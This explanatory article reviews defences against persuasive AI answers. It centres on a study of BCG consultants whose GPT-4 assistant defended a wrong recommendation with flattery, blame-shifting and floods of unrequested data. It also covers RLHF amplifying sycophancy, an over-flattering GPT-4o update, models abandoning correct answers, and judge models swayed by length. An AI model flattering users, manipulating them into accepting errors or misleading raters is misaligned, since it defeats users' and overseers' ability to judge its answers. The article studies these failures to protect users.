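# Defences against persuasive AI answers: staff training, outside fact-checking and AI judge models

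## What is being defended against, and what has been proposed?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text in reply to text. Some of their answers are wrong, and these can be hard to spot because they read as well as correct ones. A wrong answer may also repeat the user's own mistake or include arguments that persuade the user to drop a justified doubt. Companies now rely on these assistants' answers in consulting, medicine and other work where mistakes cost money or do harm, and researchers have proposed several ways to protect users.

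A group of business-school researchers gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) a case about Kleding, a fictional clothing company with three brands, for men, women and children. Its chief executive can invest in only one brand to raise revenue, and wants a short note telling him which. The consultant has a spreadsheet of figures for each brand and a set of interviews with company insiders. She gives these to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and gets back a recommendation with numbers and reasons. Something about the answer bothers her, so she asks the model whether it is right, and it sends a long, courteous reply defending its first answer. She now has to decide whether to accept the recommendation despite her doubt.

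The researchers made the case hard on purpose. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), the AI processed the surface-level numbers correctly but missed a critical insight in the interviews. So the consultant could confirm that every figure was correct and still recommend the wrong brand to the chief executive.

### How training can reward pleasing and convincing answers

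Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well. The model answers a question by making these predictions one after another. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The model often produces true sentences because its training text contains many of them.

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on why models sound so confident, describes the usual three steps. First, the developer trains the model to imitate good example answers. Human raters then compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks. Finally, the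 developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

Human raters can prefer an answer that is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a busy human rater approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the reward model's score. Correctness rises with that score only to the extent that the raters could tell right from wrong and cared more about that than about tone, length or being agreed with.

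Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for one such preference, a liking for answers that agree with the user. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters choose the answer that endorses it over the answer that corrects it 60% of the time. By the formula, the endorsing answer must score about 0.41 higher. In the idealised form of training that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If the model endorsed the false belief 30% of the time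 before this training, it will do so about 39% of the time at β = 1 and about 68% at β = 4, so a mild preference among raters can make the model endorse the belief most of the time.

Training on human ratings can increase or reduce flattery, depending on which answers the raters score higher. Had they preferred the correction 60% of the time, the same optimisation at β = 4 would have cut endorsement of the belief from 30% to about 8%. If the model almost never endorsed the belief before training, there is little for training to amplify.

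Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken view, in words like "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did so on roughly 30–40%, far too many to put down to noise. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from a larger pool produced more agreement with the mistake on the prompts where scores favoured agreement, and less on the others. Commercial developers use their own reward models, which may favour agreement more or less than these do.

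Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may reward agreement with a false claim because the agreeable answer seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's false belief. They suspect that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the question also grades the answer.

A ChatGPT user clicking a thumbs-up button is in roughly that position, and OpenAI has had an accident of this kind. On April 25, 2025, it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, as the company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal.

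There is weaker evidence that training on ratings also makes models convincing when they are wrong. *The Polite Liar* argues from incentives that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly off to a hedged one that is accurate, so training favours assertion over doubt. Wen and colleagues tried to demonstrate the effect by training models on question-answering and programming tasks. They reported that people approved the models' answers more often after training, although the answers were barely more often correct.

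*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, casts doubt on that result. They found serious bugs in the experiment's code. In the question-answering task, which was about long stories, the reward model was not given the stories, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. The model being trained was given stories cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them. When the three researchers fixed one version of the experiment and moved it to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the other versions or the part with human judges. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and object only to the claim that this experiment measured how strongly ordinary training acts on that incentive.

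Two other findings suggest that training a model to sound warmer or more persuasive can make it less accurate. In an experiment covered by the review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues retrained five models to sound warmer, and the warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Rand and colleagues, 2025) reported that the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also made them less accurate. Neither finding shows that ordinary training on ratings makes a model argue for its mistakes.

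### Error, sycophancy and persuasion

It helps to distinguish three failures, because they sway the user in different directions. Suppose the men's brand is the right choice for Kleding.

The model might recommend the women's brand because it missed a remark in an interview. This is a simple error involving no persuasion, and the model may well correct it if the consultant points to the remark.

Or the consultant might mention in her question that she likes the children's brand, and the model might then find reasons to favour it. This is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues exclude from their definition any mistake the model would have made without the user's opinion, which suggests testing for sycophancy by asking the question once with the opinion and once without. A mistake counts as sycophancy if it appears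 only when the opinion is included.

In the remaining case, the model recommends the women's brand, the consultant correctly objects, and the model gives more and more reasons for its choice until she adopts its view. The BCG researchers call it "persuasion bombing" when the model answers challenges with more persuasion instead of reconsidering.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition of persuasion as "a way of exerting influence to shape a belief or action", which covers both sound argument and manipulation, meaning influence that misstates facts or plays on people's biases. A model that talks a consultant out of a real mistake is using persuasion helpfully. The problem is persuasion in favour of a wrong answer, which can look identical to the user during the chat. Manipulation does not require false statements either. One of the tactics that MIT Sloan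 Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* lists from the BCG conversations is flooding users with data and analyses they had not requested, which could wear a reader down even if all of it were accurate.

These failures occur together in real conversations. In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes GPT-4 telling a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" while keeping to its original conclusion. The flattery served to hold the model's position, though it looks like sycophancy.

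The difference between persuasion and sycophancy matters most when the user pushes back. A model prone to persuasion responds to an objection with more argument, while a sycophantic one concedes whether or not the objection is right. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), casual, confident rebuttals led models to abandon both correct and incorrect answers. A model may stand firm because it is right or because it is defending a mistake, and it may back down because it has seen an error or just to be agreeable. Asking "are you sure?" therefore tells a consultant less than she thinks about whether the original answer was correct.

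### The human in the loop

Most organisations rely on a standard safeguard called the human in the loop, in which a person reviews the AI's output before anyone uses it. For example, a doctor reads the model's summary of a scan before it goes to the patient, or a consultant reads the recommendation before it goes to the client. Steven Randazzo, one of the BCG researchers, told Walsh about pharmaceutical executives who considered this sufficient: "Well, we have humans in the loop, so what's the big deal?"

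The arrangement already asks a lot by assuming that the reviewer knows enough to catch a mistake and has the time to look for one. It also assumes that the reviewer's judgment stays independent of the thing under review. That assumption is much less safe when a reviewer validates an answer by questioning the system that produced it than when a building inspector examines a beam, because the system can argue for its answer. Some evidence suggests that people are outmatched in such an exchange. In one experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded participants 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human persuaders.

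### Four proposed defences

Randazzo and his co-authors Akshita Joshi, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and Karim Lakhani concluded that organisations need more than a reviewer. Walsh sets out their advice, which comes to four measures:

- Train employees to recognise a model's persuasive tactics, so that they notice when an apology or a pile of figures has taken the place of a reason.
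- Check facts outside the chat, against sources that the model did not write and cannot reword.
- Ask the model for neutral, academic answers instead of confident, narrative ones, so that the wording does less to push the reader.
- Run judge models in parallel with the system people use, so that criticism of its answers doesn't depend on one employee's patience.

A judge model is a separate AI model that scores or criticises the output of another, the answering model. The researchers want it to run continuously on production output, meaning the answers users get in real work, and not only when someone becomes suspicious. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives a version of the advice that includes training and outside checks, and calls more generally for redesigning workflows so that people keep the final judgment. These recommendations come from observing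 conversations that went wrong, and other researchers have done most of the testing.

The four are not interchangeable. Training staff to recognise persuasive tactics is aimed at a model that argues. It offers little against a plain error, where there is no tactic to recognise. Staff may also miss sycophancy, because few people look for tricks in an answer that agrees with them. Asking for neutral wording has a similar limit. It might remove the compliments and sales talk, but an answer written in the style of a journal article can still recommend the wrong brand.

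In principle, checking outside the chat can catch the widest range of problems, because a company's accounts don't change with the user's opinion or the model's tone. But the results depend on what the user decides to check. In the Kleding case the figures were fine and the problem was what the answer left out, so the consultant would have had to go back to the interviews herself, without being guided by the model's summary.

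Judge models could in principle catch all three failures. A judge model doesn't have to please the consultant, and fatigue doesn't affect it after several long replies. But it is also a language model, quite possibly trained in a similar way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines models used in place of human raters, as reward models and as automatic judges, and finds that surface features such as length and list formatting sway them too easily. Well-presented answers may therefore sway a judge model in the same way that the organisation using it worried they would sway its staff.

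## What happens when a user argues with the model?

The evidence that GPT-4 argues back comes from an experiment that the business-school researchers ran at BCG in May and June 2023. The firm's global chief executive invited its consultants by email, and 758 took part. Full participation counted towards their annual bonus, which gave them a reason to try hard. Of these consultants, 373 worked on Kleding. They first had up to an hour, without AI, to decide which of the company's sales channels deserved its chief executive's attention. They then had up to an hour to work on the brand case and write a note of 500 to 750 words.

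Between the two cases, the researchers randomly split the consultants into three groups, according to Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023). One group had no AI, one had GPT-4, and one had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* reports that the consultants used GPT-4 through a custom platform that recorded and time-stamped their prompts and its responses. Graders scored each note on whether it recommended the correct brand and how persuasive it was, and the researchers interviewed consultants afterwards.

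Randazzo and his co-authors used these records for their working paper, *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, which looks at what GPT-4 did when a consultant tried to validate an answer, or find out whether it was right. Ferrazzi and Smith's *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them* lists three ways the consultants did this: they checked facts, exposed flaws or pushed back. To use made-up examples, a consultant might check a fact by asking GPT-4 to recalculate the women's brand's growth rate, expose a flaw by pointing out that the note describes the brand's margins as a strength in one paragraph and a concern in another, or push back by just writing that she would pick the men's brand.

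The researchers sorted GPT-4's replies into 14 tactics and grouped these under the three means of persuasion in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included apologising for an error while calling it minor, and setting out calculations at conspicuous length. GPT-4 sometimes shifted the blame, as in a reply Walsh quotes: "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic (logos) included comparisons between the brands, precise-looking figures, and material on the wider economy that nobody had asked for. GPT-4 appealed to emotion (pathos) by repeating the consultant's phrases back to her, praising her contributions and writing about what "we" had found.

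According to Walsh, after a first challenge GPT-4 mostly added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered her and assured her of its effort and transparency, but still did not change its conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mixture of all three appeals.

### How many consultants argued with GPT-4?

Accounts of the study disagree about its size. Walsh gives 72 consultants, as do Ferrazzi and Smith, while Stackpole gives 244. Both numbers are probably right. For the brand case, 244 of the 373 consultants had GPT-4, which is about as many as expected if two of three equal groups received it. The 72 are most likely the members of that group who tried to validate its answers.

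The number of prompts fits this reading. Walsh reports 4,339 prompts alongside the figure of 72 consultants. That would be about 60 prompts each, or one a minute for an hour, with no time to read the replies. Spread over 244 people, it is about 18 each, which is much more believable. The researchers, writing in Fortune (2026), describe nearly 5,000 interactions by 244 consultants.

If so, about 70% of the consultants with GPT-4 never made what the researchers counted as an attempt at validation. In the companion study of the same 244 people, Walsh reports that 27%, whom the researchers called self-automators, handed over the task almost entirely. Another 60% worked back and forth with GPT-4 throughout, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes resisting it. The other 14% asked only narrow questions, such as the formula for a compound growth rate, which left GPT-4 little to argue about. This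 last group recommended the correct brand most often, but nobody assigned them to work that way, so they may simply have been better consultants.

Skills4Good AI, a company that sells courses on checking AI output, adds one more number in its newsletter: 132 attempts at validation. No other account gives it, so it deserves some caution. If it is correct, the evidence for a long escalation is thinner than the phrase "persuasion bombing" suggests. With 72 people making at least one attempt each, 60 attempts are left over, and a consultant needs two of those to reach a third attempt. So at most 30 of the 72 could have made three or more. (An attempt may have covered several messages, in which case there was more room for escalation than this arithmetic allows.)

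The newsletter also claims that all 132 challenges led to escalation and none to a correction, which would be remarkable for any language model. Walsh writes only that generative AI "often" responds to validation with persuasion.

### Did the consultants give in?

A model that argues for a wrong answer does no harm if the consultant ignores it, so an organisation most needs to know how often GPT-4's reply led a consultant to drop a justified doubt. The published accounts describe this as something that can happen but give no rate. Randazzo told Walsh that people end up persuaded, or "simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the researchers' article is more cautious, saying that the flood of unrequested data "could overwhelm" users.

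The closest thing to an outcome measure is the overall result of the 2023 experiment. Fortune (2023) reported that consultants using GPT-4 did 23% worse on the business problem than those working without AI. About 84% of the consultants without AI recommended the correct brand, so the rate with GPT-4 was about 65%. Among 244 consultants, that is roughly 85 wrong recommendations, compared with an expected 39 or so without AI.

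These roughly 46 extra mistakes show that access to GPT-4 hurt performance on this task, but not that its arguments caused them. Some of the 85 were surely self-automators who pasted in GPT-4's recommendation without questioning it, and others may have read it and found it reasonable. To distinguish these people from those whom GPT-4 talked out of a correct view, the researchers would need to know what each consultant believed before and after the exchange. Better still, they could have randomly assigned some consultants to challenge GPT-4 in the chat and others to check the same answer without it.

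### Was GPT-4 wrong to defend its answer?

Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, criticises the study for using ideas about rhetoric that go back to the Greeks and a dated AI model, GPT-4. He isn't sure that the case has a correct answer, and says that as a business student he might also defend his approach against a professor's judgment. He thinks language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer, as their developers built them to do.

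The official answer to the Kleding case is less doubtful than it looks. Kleding is fictional, so the people who wrote the case decided which answer was correct. But about 84% of the consultants working without AI picked the official brand, and their choices would have been spread across all three brands if the case were just a matter of opinion. They may have agreed because BCG had trained them all to think alike, but most careful readers evidently reached the same answer from the spreadsheet and interviews.

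His remark about validation is a more serious objection. Walsh describes the consultants as probing GPT-4's suggestions "by asking for further clarification or justification". A user who asks for justification is asking for more argument and should get it. A good human analyst who still thought he was right would also send back a longer reply with more figures. Such a reply is a failure only when the conclusion is wrong and the user has given a reason to change it.

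The Kleding case makes this harder to judge, because the mistake wasn't in the figures. If a consultant had checked facts by asking GPT-4 whether the growth figures were right, the accurate answer would have been yes. GPT-4 would then have defended its recommendation without dodging her question.

The coding scheme doesn't separate these situations well either. Under Aristotle's headings, evidence is an appeal to logic, an apology is an appeal to credibility, and agreeing with the user is an appeal to emotion, so almost any polite and reasoned reply falls under at least one. I see this mainly as a measurement problem, because the labels describe how a reply works on the reader, and an honest defence of a correct answer would get many of the same labels.

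A fairer test would include cases in which the consultant objected to a correct answer from GPT-4. If GPT-4 wrote the same apologies and extra tables whether its original answer was right or wrong, users could not judge from its manner whether to believe it.

Lifshitz told Walsh that the logic of systems like GPT-4 "is designed for adoption and stickiness" and that this compromises the whole human-in-the-loop architecture. The conversations only show what GPT-4 wrote, so finding out why its training made it write that way would require comparing models trained differently, much as Shapira and colleagues compared what different reward models favour.

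The evidence is still useful despite these limitations, though it covers only one model on one task. Dozens of skilled and motivated professionals questioned the model about a case it tended to get wrong, and its replies often gave them more reasons to accept the answer without addressing the flaw.

### How can a model apologise and keep its conclusion?

A language model's apology is weaker evidence that it has reconsidered than a colleague's apology would be. The model predicts its reply piece by piece from the whole conversation so far, including the user's complaint and the model's own earlier recommendation with its supporting arguments. The complaint makes the model likely to start with an apology, but the earlier recommendation and the documents that led to it make it likely to reach the same conclusion again. Training on human ratings may strengthen the tendency to apologise, since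 raters tend to like courteous replies, without affecting the tendency to repeat the conclusion. This is a plausible explanation of the BCG conversations, though the study didn't test it.

Sometimes a model is right to apologise for an error and keep the same conclusion. Suppose GPT-4 recommends the women's brand because its revenue grew by 9%, against 7% for the men's brand. The consultant finds that the 9% should be 8%. GPT-4 apologises, corrects the figure and still recommends the women's brand, which is correct because 8% is still more than 7%.

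Suppose she then finds a remark in an interview that most of the women's brand's growth came from a one-off clearance sale. GPT-4 thanks her, apologises for not giving enough context, adds a five-year table and an outlook for the women's clothing market, and recommends the women's brand again. This reply is much like the previous one, but longer and warmer. However, the recommendation was based on the 8% growth figure, which the remark undermines, and the table doesn't show how much growth would remain without the sale.

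So the consultant should find the claim that GPT-4 gave up and check whether the recommendation depended on it. If it did, and the recommendation hasn't changed, the reply needs to include a new reason that supports the recommendation in place of that claim. The apology and the length of the table don't help her decide whether it does.

### Other experiments find models that give way

Most research on how models respond to objections has found the opposite problem, that models often abandon a sound answer when a user disputes it. Yet developers use the same models to grade answers and settle disagreements, and the models do this reasonably well. *Challenging the Evaluator* investigated this contrast by presenting the same kind of disagreement in two ways. In one, the model gave an answer and the user replied with a counterargument. In the other, the model saw both positions at once, neither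 of them from the user, and had to say which was better.

The models endorsed the counterargument more often when it came from a user in conversation. They also accepted a rebuttal more readily when it contained detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was false. Casual feedback swayed them more than a formal critique did, even when the user offered no justification. A consultant who types that she's pretty sure it's the men's brand may therefore get more agreement than one who writes a careful objection.

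This comparison keeps the content of the dispute the same. If a model sides with a claim when the user makes it but rejects the claim when it isn't attributed to anyone, then the model was already able to weigh the two positions, and it agreed in the chat partly because of who was speaking.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested models over several rounds of persuasion, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of university-level knowledge, and SALAD-Bench, a set of questions about safety. The researchers argued for a wrong option when the model had answered correctly, and for the right option when it had answered wrongly. Unlike the consultant study, this design can distinguish a model that accepts good corrections from one that accepts any argument.

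Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o, a successor to the GPT-4 that the consultants used, got only about 27% of the MMLU-Pro questions right. The researchers also reported a worrying trend towards sycophancy in newer models. They then trained a small model to resist bad arguments and accept good ones, using examples of both. On the safety questions, its accuracy under misleading persuasion rose from about 4% to about 77%. A model trained only to resist can also learn to reject corrections of real mistakes.

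Ferrazzi and Smith mention a related Stanford study, published in *Science*. Across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions in personal conflicts substantially more often than humans did, and users often preferred the more agreeable models. The study looked at personal advice rather than disputed facts, but the tendency is similar.

GPT-4 defended its answers when consultants challenged it, while many models in experiments gave theirs up. Part of the reason may be the kind of objection. In the multiple-choice experiments, the challenger argues for a particular option, and the model can agree by switching to it. A consultant who asks GPT-4 to double-check its reasoning proposes no alternative, so the easiest way for it to be agreeable is to thank her and explain the reasoning again. The consultants who named a different brand are a closer match to these experiments, but the published accounts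 don't report their results separately.

The multiple-choice experiments count changes in the final answer, while the BCG researchers coded the rhetoric of each reply. A reply that begins with warm agreement and ends with the original recommendation would count as an unchanged answer in the experiments and as emotional persuasion in the BCG study.

Models also differ. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how much a model's manner can change within days. No one appears to have repeated the consultant study with a later model, so a company can't use its results to predict whether its current assistant will argue, give in or do some of each. Newer models could be better at admitting real mistakes, but they could also be better at defending false conclusions, as Ferrazzi and Smith fear. A company can find out by giving its current model some answers known to be right and some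 known to be wrong, challenging all of them in the same words, and counting how often the model changes its position.

### What a firm reply is worth

Those two counts are enough to work out how much a user learns by challenging an answer. Suppose the consultant, after considering her own doubts, thinks there is a 70% chance that the recommendation is right. She asks the model whether it is sure. Suppose that, when asked this, the model stands by 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

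Imagine 100 such recommendations. Seventy are right, and the model stands by 56 of them. Thirty are wrong, and it stands by 18 of those. So it stands firm 74 times in total and is right in 56 of them:

P(right, given that it stood firm) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.56 / 0.74 ≈ 76%

The challenge has raised her confidence only from 70% to about 76%, which gives her little reason to send the note to the chief executive. In the other 26 cases, the model backs down. The original answer was right in 14 of those, so if the model backs down, there is still a 54% chance that she should have kept its original answer.

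The result depends on how much the model's behaviour differs between right and wrong answers. The table shows the same calculation for other invented models, always starting from 70%.

| Model | Stands firm when right | Stands firm when wrong | Chance the answer is right if it stands firm | Chance the answer is right if it backs down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model above | 80% | 60% | 76% | 54% |
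| Stubborn | 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| Agreeable | 20% | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| Good at spotting its mistakes | 90% | 20% | 91% | 23% |

The stubborn model defends almost every answer it gives, so its firmness is almost no evidence that an answer is right. When the agreeable model gives in, the chance that its original answer was right only drops from 70% to 67%. A user who doesn't know which kind of model she has can easily misread either reaction. She may keep the stubborn model's mistakes because it sounded confident, or throw away the agreeable model's good answers because it apologised.

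Asking the first model again doesn't help much, because its replies aren't independent. By the second challenge, the conversation contains the model's earlier defence, which makes another defence more likely whether or not the answer is right. Even if the replies were independent, a second firm reply would raise her confidence in the answer only to about 81%, and she would need eight firm replies in a row to pass 95%. For a single firm reply to bring her to 95%, the model would have to change about nine in ten of its wrong answers when challenged and still keep 80% of its right ones.

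Questioning a model can still be useful. Its reply may contain a page reference, a calculation or a quotation from an interview, which the consultant can check for herself. She then learns from the spreadsheet or the interview, whereas the earlier calculation covers only what she learns from whether the model sticks to its answer.

### Does asking for neutral answers help?

The 2023 experiment couldn't test the researchers' advice to ask for neutral answers, because it didn't assign any group to follow that advice. A simple, direct test would be to have a model write up the same wrong recommendation once as a sales pitch and once as a dry report, then count how many readers reject each version.

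Without such a test, the evidence is indirect. Neutral wording might make the model's answer more accurate, or it might make a wrong answer easier for the reader to resist, and these two effects need to be considered separately.

Knowledge at Wharton reports that researchers at Wharton's Generative AI Labs gave six language models graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, with and without instructions to act as an expert. The expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Asking for an academic tone is a different instruction, but it has the same weakness. It specifies the style of the answer without giving the model any new information about the question.

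The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is more encouraging. Models they retrained to sound warmer made more mistakes, and were especially likely to endorse a user's false belief when the user's message expressed sadness. Models they retrained to sound colder didn't show the same rise in errors. This gives a company choosing or training an assistant some reason to avoid a very warm one. But it is weak evidence that a consultant would benefit from adding a line to her prompt, because that doesn't change the model's training. She is also unlikely to express sadness when discussing a business case.

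It is even less certain whether neutral wording helps readers resist a wrong answer. In the BCG conversations, GPT-4 relied heavily on comparisons and figures, and an academic style encourages both. In the political experiments of Rand and colleagues, the most persuasive chatbots packed their replies with factual claims. Readers may be less wary of a wrong answer when it looks like a sober report with a table.

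Academic prose also contains more hedging, but hedges are useful only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. If a model writes "the evidence suggests" above every recommendation, the phrase doesn't help the consultant judge whether a particular one is wrong. The same problem arises when a model stands firm in an argument.

There is better evidence for having the user present the disagreement neutrally. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, the models did better when the disputed claim didn't come from the user. A consultant can arrange this herself by opening a new chat, attaching the spreadsheet and interviews, and writing that two analysts disagree. One recommends the women's brand for its growth, and the other recommends the men's brand because the women's growth came from a clearance sale. She asks which recommendation the documents support better, without saying which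 analyst she is.

In the new chat, the model has no opinion of hers to agree with and no earlier defence of its own to continue. She still has to present the two positions evenly. If she pastes in GPT-4's polished 700-word note next to a single line of her own, the model is likely to favour the note, because models acting as judges tend to reward length and formatting. The order of the positions can also affect the answer, so it is worth asking again with them swapped. A good argument for the wrong side can still persuade a model acting as a judge.

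A fresh chat helps a consultant least when she has only a vague feeling that something is off. She has no alternative position to give the model, so she can only ask the original question again. The same model would then read the same interviews and could easily miss the same remark.

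## Does training people to recognise persuasion protect them?

The BCG researchers want employers to teach staff the tactics they saw GPT-4 use, such as apologising for an error while calling it minor. No study has directly tested such a course. The closest evidence comes from older experiments on warning people about persuasion, newer experiments with chatbots, and a BCG result that complicates the recommendation.

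The idea behind the training is familiar from shopping, where a customer who notices that the sales assistant praises every jacket starts to ignore the praise. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) sets out how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. A later review, *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025), divides this knowledge into familiarity with common marketing tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to gain by using them.

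The BCG researchers' advice is mostly about tactics. Most experiments have instead tested warnings about goals, in which people learn that someone wants to change their minds. A chatbot's goals are also harder to think about, since GPT-4 had no financial stake in the women's brand.

### Do warned people resist more?

People who are warned about a persuasive message usually resist it better, if they care about the topic and have time to think. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined experiments in which some participants learned that a message arguing against their view was coming. In 17 studies that measured opinions after the message, the opinions of warned people moved 0.38 standard deviations less than those of unwarned people. If 100 unwarned people were lined up from least to most persuaded, the average warned person would stand at about number 35 instead of number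 50.

The warnings reduced the messages' effect but did not eliminate it. In seven studies with a suitable comparison, people who got both the warning and the message still ended up closer to the message's position than people who got neither.

The content of the warning made little difference. Participants who knew only that the speaker meant to persuade them resisted about as much as those who also knew the topic and which side the speaker would take. Distraction and personal relevance mattered far more. When researchers gave people a distracting task between the warning and the message, the warning's effect disappeared. Six experiments compared topics that affected participants personally with topics that didn't, for instance by telling students that a new university policy would start at once or only years later. Warnings had a large effect when the topic affected participants personally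 (0.92 standard deviations) and essentially none when it didn't.

Wood and Quinn conclude from this pattern that warned people resist by thinking in a biased way. They use the time before the message to build a case for what they already believe and to find fault with the other side. Participants resisted strongly in three studies that required them to write down their thoughts before the message.

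A warning would help a consultant hold on to the view she had before she opened the chat. That would protect her if she had correctly settled on the men's brand, but hurt her if she had settled on the wrong brand and the assistant was right. It would do little for a consultant who hands GPT-4 the whole task and forms her first opinion by reading its answer, as the self-automators in the BCG study did, because she has no view of her own to defend. A company that wants to use warnings should probably also ask staff to write down a provisional answer first, though these experiments didn't test that combination.

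Wood and Quinn also found that warnings can briefly have the opposite effect. In 20 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, people moved towards the view they were about to hear, especially if they expected to hear it from an expert. Wood and Quinn suggest that people agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift mostly disappeared if the experimenter cancelled the message, so a trainer who stresses how persuasive AI is is unlikely to do lasting harm this way.

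### A short warning before a political chat

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tried the same approach with chatbots in two experiments on 3,208 Americans. Each participant gave an opinion on a political topic, exchanged at least three rounds of messages with a model instructed to change that opinion, and then gave the opinion again. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning, while the control group read none. The warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

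In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. This experiment had an extra group that also learned which side the model would argue for. The model argued against each participant's first answer, unless that answer was near the middle of the scale, in which case its side was random.

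The warning reduced the shift towards the model's side by 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100 in the first experiment and by 3.2 points in the second. The second figure is less certain, and its margin of error just reaches zero. Telling people which side the model would take reduced the shift by 3.5 points, which was not clearly better than the general warning. That fits the older finding that the content of a warning matters little.

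Orchinik and Rand pooled these results and estimated that warnings cut belief change by 48% (95% confidence interval about 37% to 60%). They included every study their team had run on such warnings and political persuasion, so they left out no failed experiments. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance.

### Did the warning remove half the persuasion or a quarter?

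The researchers also pooled the results in points and found that the warning reduced belief change by 2.06 points. People in the control group moved by 8.42 points, so the reduction was about 24%, half the headline figure.

The two percentages come from different ways of averaging. Orchinik and Rand got 48% by calculating a separate percentage for each of 32 combinations of warning with topic or style of argument, then averaging them. The 24% is one overall average divided by another, and those two averages can weight the experiments differently.

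Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the warning halves persuasion in both experiments, from 4 points to 2 in the first and from 12 points to 6 in the second. The first experiment is larger and measures the warning's effect more precisely, so it gets 90% of the weight when the researchers average the reductions:

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4 points

If the two control groups get equal weight, their average shift is 8 points. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives 30%, even though the warning halved persuasion in both experiments.

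Something like this probably happened. The pooled reduction of 2.06 points is close to the 1.8 points in the first experiment, which had a margin of error only a third as wide as the second's. The control figure of 8.42 is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3, as one would expect if the two experiments produced quite different amounts of persuasion.

So the 24% isn't a more accurate version of the 48%, but there is some reason to think 48% is too high. The second experiment spread its participants over 15 topics and three conditions, leaving about 27 people in each group. If one topic's control group shifts a lot by chance, the warning's percentage reduction on that topic looks bigger. Dividing by that larger shift also shrinks the margin of error, so the inflated result gets extra weight in the average.

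There is also an error in the other direction, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Since the model usually argued in the milder direction, some of the 8.42 points probably weren't due to persuasion, so no warning could have removed them. A reasonable estimate of the reduction is between a quarter and a half, which is a good result for one paragraph of text.

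### Fifteen minutes as a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which trainees play the part of a language model being trained. They first predict the next word in a text, then answer questions by imitating good examples, and finally choose which of two acceptable answers a reward model would prefer. Their score changes after each choice. During the tutorial, they also produce persuasive messages about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

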